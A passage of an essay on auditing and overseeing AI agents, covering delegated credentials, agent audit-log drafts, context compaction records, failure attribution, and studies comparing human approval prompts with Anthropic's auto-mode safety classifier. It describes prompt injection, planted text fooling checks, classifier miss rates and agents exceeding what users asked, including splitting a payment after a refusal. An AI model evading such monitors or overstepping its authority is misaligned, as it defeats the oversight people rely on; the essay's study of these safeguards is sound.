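At the Post Office, subpostmasters had to cover the shortfalls. If a fault created a shortfall and the subpostmaster paid it, the Post Office lost little, and admitting the fault would have cast doubt on earlier convictions. Nobody there had the same reason to keep looking for an explanation. An automatic limit would not have helped much, since a branch could plausibly have been missing £24,000. The subpostmasters needed access to the archive and an investigator who did not work for the Post Office or Fujitsu.

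A company that uses an AI agent could face either problem. If the agent overpays a supplier, the company bears the loss and has good reason to read the transcript closely. If the company dismisses a clerk because the agent's log shows her approving the payment, she needs to see the transcript and to know who else could have used her account. If she received only a summary chosen by the company, she would be in much the same position as a subpostmaster with a Horizon printout.

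## Identity and records for AI agents, 2023–2026

In December 2023, Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, one of the first detailed proposals for controlling AI agents. They suggested seven practices, including limits on an agent's actions, automatic monitoring and a reliable way to switch the agent off. Another was attributability, which means that someone harmed by an agent can trace the agent to a person responsible for it.

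*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Chan and colleagues, proposed more specific measures. An agent identifier lets people and services know that they are dealing with an AI agent, and which one. Real-time monitoring flags suspicious activity during a run, and an activity log records some of the agent's inputs and outputs for later investigation. Nian and colleagues note that the paper outlined these mechanisms but did not build a complete audit system. Later researchers have had to work out what an identifier proves, what a log should contain and who should keep it.

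### Shared accounts and borrowed tokens

Suppose the company with 200 invoices also runs a purchasing agent and an expenses agent. All three agents sign in to the payment software through one service account, which is an account for software rather than a person. The payment log shows that "finance-bot" paid £48,000, but not which agent sent the payment or who started that agent. If the company suspects one agent and closes the account, all three agents lose access.

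The company could instead let the invoice agent use the finance manager's token, a piece of text that a program presents in place of a password. Many tokens work for anyone who holds a copy. The log would then show that the manager made the payment, much as Horizon's records showed that a subpostmaster had reversed a bill payment when the software had done it.

The token also lets the agent do everything the manager can. She is allowed to release payments above £10,000, so the agent can release the £48,000 itself, and the log will record this as her approval. The company's list of permissions still shows separation of duties, but one program now holds both roles. If the company dismissed the manager over the payment, she would have trouble proving that she had never seen it.

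### A signed grant with limits and an expiry time

A safer arrangement gives each agent its own identity and a separate permission for each job. For the invoice run, it could work like this:

1. The finance manager asks the agent to pay the invoices, and the company's sign-in service confirms who she is.
2. The service issues a grant, a small file that names the manager as the source of the authority and the agent as the one using it. The grant works only with the payment software, allows payments of up to £10,000 each and expires at six that evening.
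3. The service signs the grant with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the service issued the grant and that nobody has changed it.
4. The agent attaches the grant to each payment request and signs the request with its own private key. A thief who copies the grant cannot use it without that key.
5. The payment software checks the signatures, the limit and the time. It then records both the manager and the agent with the payment.

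If the agent asks a sub-agent to look up a supplier's account, the service issues a narrower grant that allows only the lookup, perhaps for ten minutes. This grant lists the manager, the agent and the sub-agent in order, so an auditor can trace who delegated to whom.

The limits protect the company only if software enforces them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an audit of three toolkits for building agents. All three could restrict which tools an agent may use, but none checked the values in individual calls by default. An agent with permission to make payments could therefore make one of any size unless the company added its own check.

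An expiry time doesn't prevent a double payment either. When an agent retries a step or restarts after a crash, it may obtain a new single-use token for an approval it has already used. The agent then uses each valid token only once but pays the supplier twice. According to Shah and Kathrotia, the service that issues the tokens had to prevent this by keeping its own permanent count of how often the agent had used each approval.

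### Drafts for a common record

Agents often deal with agents that belong to other organisations. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks his agent for a cheap flight. His agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and he ends up with a business-class ticket he cannot cancel. To find out which agent made the mistake, he needs to link records from all three organisations.

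Kühlewind and Birkholz propose four kinds of record, which share a trace number:

- Interaction records contain what the user asked for, approved or refused.
- Action records describe what happened at the service that carried out a request. The service writes down the request it received, not the agent's account of it.
- Delegation records show who passed authority to whom, and within what limits.
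- Authorisation transition records show each change in what the agent may do.

The samples in the document show why an auditor needs more than the action records. In one, an agent uses write permission to add an event to a calendar at 10.00. In another, with the same trace number, the user approves a change from read-only to read and write access at 10.02. If both came from a real run, the agent would have acted two minutes before it had permission. This is presumably an accident, since the samples only illustrate the format, but an auditor who had only the calendar record would miss the discrepancy.

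*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies a single record format in more detail. In the March 2026 version, every record has eleven mandatory fields, including the time, the agent's identity and version, the type of action, its outcome and the hash of the previous record. No mandatory field records who approved the action, though an optional field covers someone who intervenes or overrides the agent. When the agent escalates a question to a person, the record names that person but has no field for the answer.

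Sharif's sample log covers a £500 payment in six records. The agent made the "approve" decision itself, with a confidence of 0.97, and no person appears in any of the records. A company might accept this for £500, but if its rules require a manager's approval, it will have to add a field to record it.

Both documents are Internet-Drafts, not standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and it lapses after six months unless someone renews it. Both documents are individual submissions and carry a notice that they should be cited only as work in progress. Sharif issued a revised version in August 2026.

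Other drafts disagree about who should sign the records. Sharif's optional signature uses the agent's own key, so an attacker who takes over the agent and its key can sign false entries. Under AGTP-LOG, another IETF draft, the log's operator signs the entries instead. Emirdag (2026), in *SCITT AI Agent Execution*, argues that an independent party should hold the evidence, because a company can alter any log it controls. A log operator's signature helps the invoice company if someone hijacks its agent, but a clerk or supplier in a dispute with the company needs the record kept where the company can't change it.

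### Five dimensions of auditability

A company needs to know whether its log will be good enough for an audit, whatever format it chooses. Nian and colleagues address this with their five dimensions, which they derive from what an auditor has to establish.

| Dimension | What the auditor has to establish | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did | Share of relevant actions in the log; share of the necessary fields in each entry |
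| Lifecycle coverage | What stage the run had reached, including any retries and approvals | Share of stages in the log; amount of activity in the missing ones |
| Policy checkability | Whether the agent followed the rules | Share of rules that the log can settle; time from a breach to its discovery |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was behind the action | Share of actions with a complete delegation chain; average length of chain recovered |
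| Evidence integrity | Whether someone could have altered the log | Four levels of protection; time needed to verify the log |

A log can do well on one measure and badly on a related one. Suppose the invoice agent's log lists all 800 tool calls but records only the time and the tool's name for each, while the auditor also needs the supplier, the amount and the result. The log covers 100 per cent of the actions but has only 40 per cent of the necessary fields.

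Lifecycle coverage matters because an action's meaning can depend on what happened before it. If the invoice agent splits the £48,000 into smaller payments after a refusal, and the log omits the refusal, those payments look like ordinary bills.

The scale has four levels of integrity: no protection, an append-only log, a hash chain, and digital signatures. It does not separately account for storing a hash outside the company, so even the top level may offer little protection against a company that holds the signing key.

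Nian and colleagues also propose an "Auditability Card", on which developers would answer a question about each dimension and say what happens if logs go missing. On their sample card for Aegis, a tool some of them built to check agents' calls, they write that it has no built-in means of recovery if this happens.

### A payment with no approver's name

The result about undecidable rules is easiest to see in a single log entry. Suppose the company requires a manager to approve every payment above £10,000 beforehand, and the auditor finds this:

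| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 10.42 |
| Agent | Invoice agent |
| Run started by | Records clerk |
| Tool call | Submit payment |
| Amount | £48,000 |
| Approval | Yes, at 10.41 |
| Result | Bank accepted payment |

The auditor can see that the rule applies and that an approval came before the payment. But the approver might have been a manager, the clerk who started the run or the agent itself, so the auditor cannot tell from the log whether the payment complied with the rule.

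In a slightly simplified notation, let F be the set of fields that an auditor needs to apply a rule, and let R be the set of fields that the log preserves across all the entries that could help. The auditor can decide the rule only if R contains everything in F:

F ⊆ R

Here F consists of the amount, the time of payment, the time of approval and the approver's identity. R contains all of these except the approver's identity, so the rule is undecidable. The company adds nothing to R by logging more entries with the same fields.

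Nian and colleagues concede that this result is not deep, and it follows almost directly from their definition of a decidable rule. It is still useful because a company can list its rules and the fields each one needs, then find any missing fields before the agent starts work. The company does have to identify those fields correctly. A payment of £600 complies with this rule whoever approved it, so the missing name does not matter in that case.

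"Undecidable" also means only that the log can't settle the matter. The auditor could still ask the managers or search their email. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, give an invented example of how awkward this can be. A bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and investigators have to piece together who approved that version from configuration files, tracking tools and email threads. They want organisations to record approvals, and the reasons for them, in the same log as technical events. Their design covers how an organisation trains, approves and deploys a model, so a company with an agent would have to add the agent's tool calls.

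Missing approvals are a problem in existing agent logs too. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed recorded test runs through a program that checks rules spanning several steps. The recordings rarely included approvals and never included times. With general rules, the program caught most attacks, but it also flagged 29.3 per cent of harmless runs because it lacked this information.

Adding the approver's name to the log solves the problem only if the company also controls who can act under that name. If the agent used the manager's token, her name will appear in the new field, and the payment will seem to comply with the rule.

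### Tests of scanning, checking and recovery

Nian and colleagues support their argument with tests of three tools from their own group. One, which scans an agent's code for security flaws, flagged 617 in six open-source projects and rated 269 critical. About 64 per cent concerned tools that accept any text the model supplies without checking it.

The scan is indirect evidence about record-keeping because it looked for security flaws, not missing log fields. A system with such flaws may well produce unreliable records, but confirming this would require examining them. Some of the 617 findings may also be false alarms, since only 134 were in the scanner's most confident group. When the researchers ran a later version on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms. Most of those reflected a deliberate feature of OpenClaw, so the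 same proportion may not apply to the six projects.

Aegis checks each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also adds a signed record of each call and decision to a hash chain. Across 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. By comparison, a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis would add about seven seconds to the 800 calls in the invoice run, not counting the time people spend reviewing held calls.

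These figures are good evidence that checking and recording every call would not slow agents down too much. The evidence that Aegis makes the right decisions is weaker. It blocked all 48 attacks in the test, but these were prepared examples, not attacks by someone actively trying to get past it. It also wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls, a rate that would mean about ten needless interruptions in the invoice run. Its records show which agent made a call, but not the full delegation chain behind it.

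The remaining tool helps when several agents have worked on a document and their logs are missing. As each agent writes, the software slightly biases the agent's word choices according to a secret key. Someone with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote each passage. In tests with four to six agents, the method correctly attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the text.

When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, the method identified the correct agent in 21.5 to 24.5 per cent of cases, while other methods managed at most 4.2 per cent. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17 to 25 per cent of the time, but the other methods scored far below that, so the test probably demanded more than picking one name from a list. A company has to install the method before its agents start writing, and the method cannot recover a missing approval.

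### Recording changes to the agent's working text

A log of tool calls also omits much of what happens between them. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context. On a long run, the software around the model, called the harness, replaces older text with a summary, a process known as compaction.

Suppose the company tells the invoice agent never to pay an account whose details have changed in the past month. After 90 invoices, the harness summarises the earlier text and omits this instruction. The agent then pays the fraudster. The log shows an ordinary payment, with no record of why the agent disregarded the instruction.

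In November 2026 Shah and Kathrotia proposed recording every transfer of information between the context, the history of the run, the agent's long-term memory and the outside world. They identify eight kinds of transfer, including compaction, writing to memory, handing a task to another agent and undoing earlier steps. Each record contains hashes of the input and output, labels showing where the material came from, and the results of any checks. The record of a compaction also lists which of the user's instructions survived, so the auditor would see that the rule about changed accounts disappeared after invoice 90.

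The harness writes these records because the model may misreport what it read. The harness also cannot rely on a statement within a text that the text comes from a trusted source. In the replay study, a single planted line caused a simple source check to miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged.

Other studies that Shah and Kathrotia cite suggest that the problem is common. In one set of tests, compaction preserved only 17 per cent of users' constraints on average, while extracting the constraints separately and keeping them in view preserved most. In another study, a harness cancelled some steps and removed them from the context, but data left on the model's server still changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases.

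Shah and Kathrotia tested their design on 240 runs. They planted faults in 120 of them, with 20 runs for each of six kinds of fault, and left the other 120 without faults.

| Type of record | Faults detected | Sound runs wrongly flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard trace of events | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Log of tool calls | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, with checks that need no model | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
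| Transfer records, with all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Removing the fields that link each piece of text to its source reduced the share of faulty steps identified from 98.3 to 48.3 per cent. This suggests that these fields matter more than any other part of the record, at least for these faults.

The same people designed the records and planted the faults, so the results mainly show that the records contain enough information to find six known problems. Real failures may differ from these. There were no false alarms in 120 sound runs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.5 per cent. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that the design still needs testing on live systems.

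Writing a basic record took a median of 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds, depending on the type of transfer. Aegis adds a much longer delay, but it also scans the content of each call and sends it to a separate program. Checking whether a summary has kept an instruction but reworded it requires another call to a language model, which takes much longer than writing a basic record.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

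Even with a full transcript, someone has to find the mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), by Zhang and colleagues, tested whether language models could identify the agent and the step that people had marked as responsible for each failed run by a team of agents. Of the three methods tried, the best at naming the agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time, and the best at naming the step was right 14.2 per cent of the time. Shah and Kathrotia cite the second figure as evidence that current logs help little. Models also did badly at locating the errors that people had marked in TRAIL, another 2025 collection of transcripts.

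A failure often becomes visible long after the step that caused it. The invoice agent might misread the £4,800 at call 41 and submit the payment at call 43, but the error appears only when the totals disagree after call 800. Someone reading backwards has to work out which earlier calls affected the total.

DeFA, a method published in October 2026, builds a graph of which events depended on which others and works back from the failure. According to Shah and Kathrotia, on the 2025 transcripts it identified both the agent and the step responsible more accurately than the other methods in its evaluation. DeFA has to infer the connections from the text, whereas transfer records would show many of them directly.

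The 98.3 per cent in Shah and Kathrotia's own test came from new runs in which they had planted faults in known places. They created these runs because the older transcripts lack the transfers they wanted to record. The 14.2 per cent came from failures that nobody had planted, so the higher figure does not measure progress since 2025.

A failure may not always have one correct step to blame. Another study from October 2026 examined software repairs that passed their tests but left a security hole. The mistake rarely began in the edit that introduced the hole. The judges who reviewed the transcripts agreed more often about the type of mistake than about the turn where it began, and agreed least when they could see only the finished file. Some of the models' low scores may therefore reflect doubtful answer keys. Benchmarks that treat human labels as correct also can't measure how often people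 get the step wrong.

Identifying the step that failed does not determine who should be held responsible for it. The invoice agent misread the figure at call 41, but someone at the company had decided to let it pay without checking the amount against a purchase order. Shah and Kathrotia likewise distinguish tracing a technical failure from assigning legal or organisational responsibility.

### The cost of keeping and reading logs

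In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) give the example of a bank whose agents check new customers' identities and credit histories. They argue that logs of every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be too expensive to store and process.

Published estimates suggest that basic records take up little storage. Sharif puts a full record at no more than about 2,000 bytes, so two records for each of the 800 calls in the invoice run would take up to about 3 megabytes. An agent that produces 10,000 records a day would need between 3.6 and 7.2 gigabytes for a year, before compression, which is a trivial amount for most companies.

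The objection is stronger for very large operations and when complete content is saved. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a run with a thousand transfers produces half a megabyte of records, but a company with a million such runs a day would add half a terabyte each day. If the agent works by looking at a screen, saving every screenshot from one of those runs could take from hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes.

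Srikumar and Nguyen recommend keeping detailed logs where the risk is high and less detailed ones elsewhere, so that an agent checking loan applications gets more scrutiny than one summarising meetings. They point out that network security teams record only a sample of traffic, such as one packet in a thousand. Sampling works for measuring traffic, but at that rate a company whose agent pays invoices would have only a one in a thousand chance of having a record of any particular payment. The company would do better to record every payment and save space by recording less about the agent's harmless lookups.

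Reviewing logs can cost more than keeping them. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's system for screening its models' output once raised computing costs by 23 per cent. The company cut the increase to about 1 per cent by running an inexpensive check on all output and an expensive one only on what the first check flags. The same approach could work for agents, provided that the first check can detect suspicious payments.

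### Privacy

A detailed log duplicates everything the agent has handled, including customers' messages and suppliers' bank details. Sharif therefore requires the audit record to contain hashes instead of raw inputs and outputs. A company that needs the original text has to keep it in a separate system with its own access controls.

A hash does not hide a value well when there are few possible values. Someone trying to find the date of birth behind a hash can hash all 36,500 or so dates in the past century and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for identifiers. An outsider without the secret key cannot run this search on them.

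Hashes also make the log less useful. If the company keeps only a hash of the payment instruction, an auditor cannot read the £48,000 in it or compare it with the invoice. The company could keep the text for a limited time and let only auditors open it, but a mistake discovered after that would be harder to explain. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established which privacy measures would leave enough detail for an audit.

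People may also have a legal right to have their data erased, but erasing an entry breaks the chain if each entry contains a hash of the one before. Sharif replaces the erased entry with a marker that gives the date and reason and preserves the original hash, so that the rest of the chain can still be checked. A dishonest company could use the same procedure to destroy an embarrassing entry, although the marker would show that it had erased something.

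Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that a trace number, which follows a task from one service to the next, also allows those services to combine what they know about the user. They suggest encrypting the number so that only the auditor can read it, or using a different number with each service. Shah and Kathrotia describe a Chinese identity system that links every agent to a verified legal owner but divides the information between two public agencies, so anyone who wants to identify the owner has to compel both to disclose their part.

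### Records in several hands

The company that runs an agent seldom holds all the evidence. For the invoice run, the model provider may have a record of the requests it processed, the bank has records of the payments, and each supplier has its own copy of the invoice. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend a shared format, which would help an investigator combine these records, but only if the organisations agree to hand them over.

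Scattered records also have an advantage, because the company cannot quietly change the bank's copy. Kühlewind and Birkholz use this by having each party record its own part, so that an auditor can check the agent's records against those of the services it used. They also let agents exchange records directly and store them without an outside custodian, which is simpler but requires more trust in whoever runs each agent.

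Nian and colleagues list as unsolved the problem of how several organisations, each holding part of the record, could reach a joint verdict without any of them seeing the whole record. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design cannot deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with operators who all collude. If the booking agency keeps no record, the traveller may be able to show that he asked for a cheap flight and that the airline received an order for business class, but he won't know whether his own agent or the agency's agent changed the request, or who owes him a refund.

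## Approving an agent's actions, 2025–2026

Many agent developers rely on permission prompts, which ask a person to approve a proposed action, to stop harmful actions before they happen. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval before writing to a file or running a command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026, Anthropic gave most of these decisions to a program, after a test in which people approved 86 per cent of the dangerous commands they saw.

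### What a permission prompt shows

A typical prompt shows the proposed action and lets the user allow it once, always allow actions of that kind, or refuse. If the invoice agent asked before each of its 800 calls and the manager spent ten seconds on each prompt, she would need more than two hours. Three quarters of the prompts would be for steps that move no money, such as opening an invoice.

An approval prompt may also contain too little information for the user to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents that damaged or lost files, gives the example of the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang et al., 2026) surveyed approval designs and found that users get the most information when they approve a whole plan or a file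 edit with the changed lines marked. They get the least from the most common kind of prompt, which shows a single raw command.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about approving agents' actions. The practitioners considered how risky an action was, how far its effects reached, whether it fitted the task and where the agent was running. These criteria are sensible, but a one-line command often doesn't give users enough information to apply them. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired of the prompts.

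*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) studied 16 people, of whom 13 said they chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts and only three said they read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* suggests that automatic approval can contribute to incidents. Of the 290 incident reports it covers, 105 involved a problem with the user's review. More of these involved automatic approval (80) than an uninformative prompt (31), and a few involved both. Incident reports cannot show how often prompts fail overall.

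### Automation complacency

Psychologists studied this kind of supervision long before AI agents existed. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work turns the operator into a supervisor but removes the practice needed to step in when the machine fails. For example, a clerk who no longer matches invoices to purchase orders will gradually forget which suppliers tend to send odd bills.

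Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed later experiments in 2010 and concluded that people become complacent, checking a usually reliable machine too little, mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. Complacency affected experts as well as novices. Permission prompts create much the same conditions, since they interrupt a programmer who is busy with something else, and nearly all the earlier prompts were harmless.

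### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5 per cent for people who had used it about ten times.

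Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise agents. New users approve each action before it runs, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary.

The figures could also mean that supervision declined. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more human input however carefully anyone is watching. An agent that runs without approvals also has more opportunity to go wrong before the user notices. Anthropic mentions the possibility of harder tasks, and adds that the product's original settings pushed new users towards approving each action.

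In about 32 per cent of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, which suggests that the user was paying attention. Another 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent because the user had already got enough help. These reasons don't show which of the two interpretations is right. To find out, Anthropic would need to know how many harmful actions each group stopped and how many it missed, which the study did not measure.

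In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined whether individual reviewers' scrutiny declined over time. They followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22 per cent between the earliest and latest tenths of reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

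Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust does, because reviewers who trusted the agents more but checked just as thoroughly would have kept commenting. This is fairly weak evidence, since better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on. Developers updated the agents during the study, and Yu and colleagues did not directly measure the code's quality. They acknowledge that they can't establish the cause.

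### The classifier in Claude Code

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most approval prompts. It uses another language model as a classifier to decide whether a proposed action may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot bias the classifier toward approval. It also removes the results that tools return, because a file or web page might contain an attacker's instructions. The classifier therefore evaluates the agent's actions, unlike monitors that read a model's reasoning. A separate filter scans incoming text for hidden instructions and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

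At the invoice company, this design could catch the agent trying to change a supplier's bank details, because the manager had asked the agent only to pay invoices. It would not catch the agent paying £48,000 instead of £4,800, because the classifier would receive the payment request but not the text of the invoice.

The classifier runs before actions that could do serious damage, such as commands to the operating system, web requests and calls to outside services. Low-risk actions, such as reading a file, and actions the user has approved in advance go ahead without it. Auto mode suspends the broadest advance approvals, those that would let the agent run almost any program.

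It checks an action in up to two stages. In the first, the classifier gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. Only if it flags the action does it reason through the case more carefully. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees and on 52 real cases in which the agent had done more than the user wanted:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions missed |
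|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 10 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. People find this difficult to judge too, because a request to tidy something up seldom says what the agent may delete.

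When the classifier blocks an action, the software tells the agent why and instructs it to find a safer method without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user what to do. If the agent is running unattended, the software ends the session instead. A false alarm therefore usually makes the agent try once more, without interrupting anyone.

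### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. Later versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic justified the change in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) by comparing the classifier with human reviewers.

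A research company hired by Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers to do programming work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about how they responded to prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, whatever the tester chose. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with the classifier's on the same commands.

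| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The human testers caught 13.6 per cent of the commands and the classifier caught 89 per cent. (Anthropic gives the totals for each and the figures 800 and 6; the other figures in the table are calculated from these.) Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, because the testers refused just six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed.

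The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits the research on complacency, but fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because they approved most of the dangerous commands even near the start. Some may not have understood the commands, and others may not have cared what happened in a test environment.

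Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, and it reports that teams and businesses using auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, so programmers working on a live customer database might be more careful. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in this study, and a reviewer who blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent.

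The gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is nevertheless too wide to dismiss just because of who paid for the test. It is good evidence that the classifier does better than people who click through a stream of routine prompts, but much weaker evidence about how it compares with a specialist who examines a few important actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

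Anthropic also reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes. The approval rate alone is little evidence of how carefully users review prompts, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 per cent of them. The rejection rate for plans suggests that people do read them, though they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they found a danger.

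Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have done different work.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts for Anthropic against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09 per cent of the attacks even with permission checks turned off, so this test can't show how much protection the classifier added. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a comment also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant approval requests don't keep people safe. But he notes that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands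 got past the classifier, and he wants more independent confirmation of the injection results.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently evaluated an earlier version of auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They found that it missed 81.0 per cent of harmful actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks. Anthropic had reported a miss rate of 17 per cent, but for a different kind of workload.

### Ten harmful actions in 10,000

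A detection rate of 89 per cent does not mean that 89 per cent of blocked actions are harmful. That share also depends on how rare harmful actions are. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and the classifier catches 89 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless ones:

- Harmful actions caught: 10 × 0.89 = 8.9, or about 9
- Harmful actions missed: about 1
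- False alarms: 9,990 × 0.004 = 39.96, or about 40

The classifier blocks about 49 actions, and only about 18 per cent of them are harmful. The proportion changes sharply with the number of harmful actions:

| Harmful actions in 10,000 | Caught | False alarms | Share of blocked actions that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89 | 40 | 69% |
| 10 | 9 | 40 | 18% |
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 2% |

The two rates come from different tests, so the calculation is only an illustration. The 89 per cent is for the clearly dangerous commands in the study of 1,053 testers, and the 0.4 per cent is for ordinary work by Anthropic's employees. An attacker who looks for actions that the classifier tends to miss could also succeed much more often than the average suggests.

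The first stage's false-alarm rate of 8.5 per cent explains why Anthropic added the second stage. At that rate there would be about 850 false alarms, and a user who had to deal with them all would soon be as tired as before. A person who reviewed only the 49 blocked actions would find about one in five harmful, instead of one in a thousand, and would have more reason and more time to read each one. She would not see the harmful action that the classifier missed, which someone would have to find by checking the results.

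### Reviewing plans, steps or results

Checking results is also harder than it sounds. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete short programming tasks with an agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests did not detect. The instructions warned participants that these tests covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond the supplied tests, but it was often the wrong kind, such as rerunning an example that already worked or asking the agent to check its own code.

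In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the total was not zero. In 35 cases participants obtained evidence that exposed the fault, but in five of these they did not realise what it meant.

Participants were more alert just after the agent had visibly failed. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence of how quickly vigilance fades. People with more programming skill found more faults, but those with more experience of AI agents did not. The experienced users in Anthropic's February study, who interrupted the agent more often, therefore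 may not have caught more mistakes.

A step-by-step account of the work may not help much either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them the agent had estimated the children's price because it could not find the real one, and only three participants noticed.

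In the second study, participants judged finished answers using different summaries. They recognised 39 per cent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65 per cent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though they took longer with the list. The summaries covered different tasks, which may account for some of the difference. But participants often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. The invoice agent's steps would look reasonable too, whereas a listed requirement that the amount match the purchase order would direct the manager to the error.

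Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface organized around requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

Reviewing a plan beforehand helps catch a misunderstood goal, but it cannot reveal a mistake the agent has yet to make. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people could edit an agent's plan and then supervise its steps. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite it as evidence that taking part in the planning did not give people an appropriate level of trust. The experiment used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model than those in current agents, so people might judge today's plans differently.

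Salerno and colleagues describe two other experiments on when to ask for approval. In one, 48 participants preferred confirming an agent's work at points during a task to confirming it only at the end. In the other, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules they wrote in advance blocked fewer unauthorised actions than either approving each action or leaving the decision to a model. Writing good rules is evidently difficult, although participants also approved most of the unauthorised actions when the agent asked.

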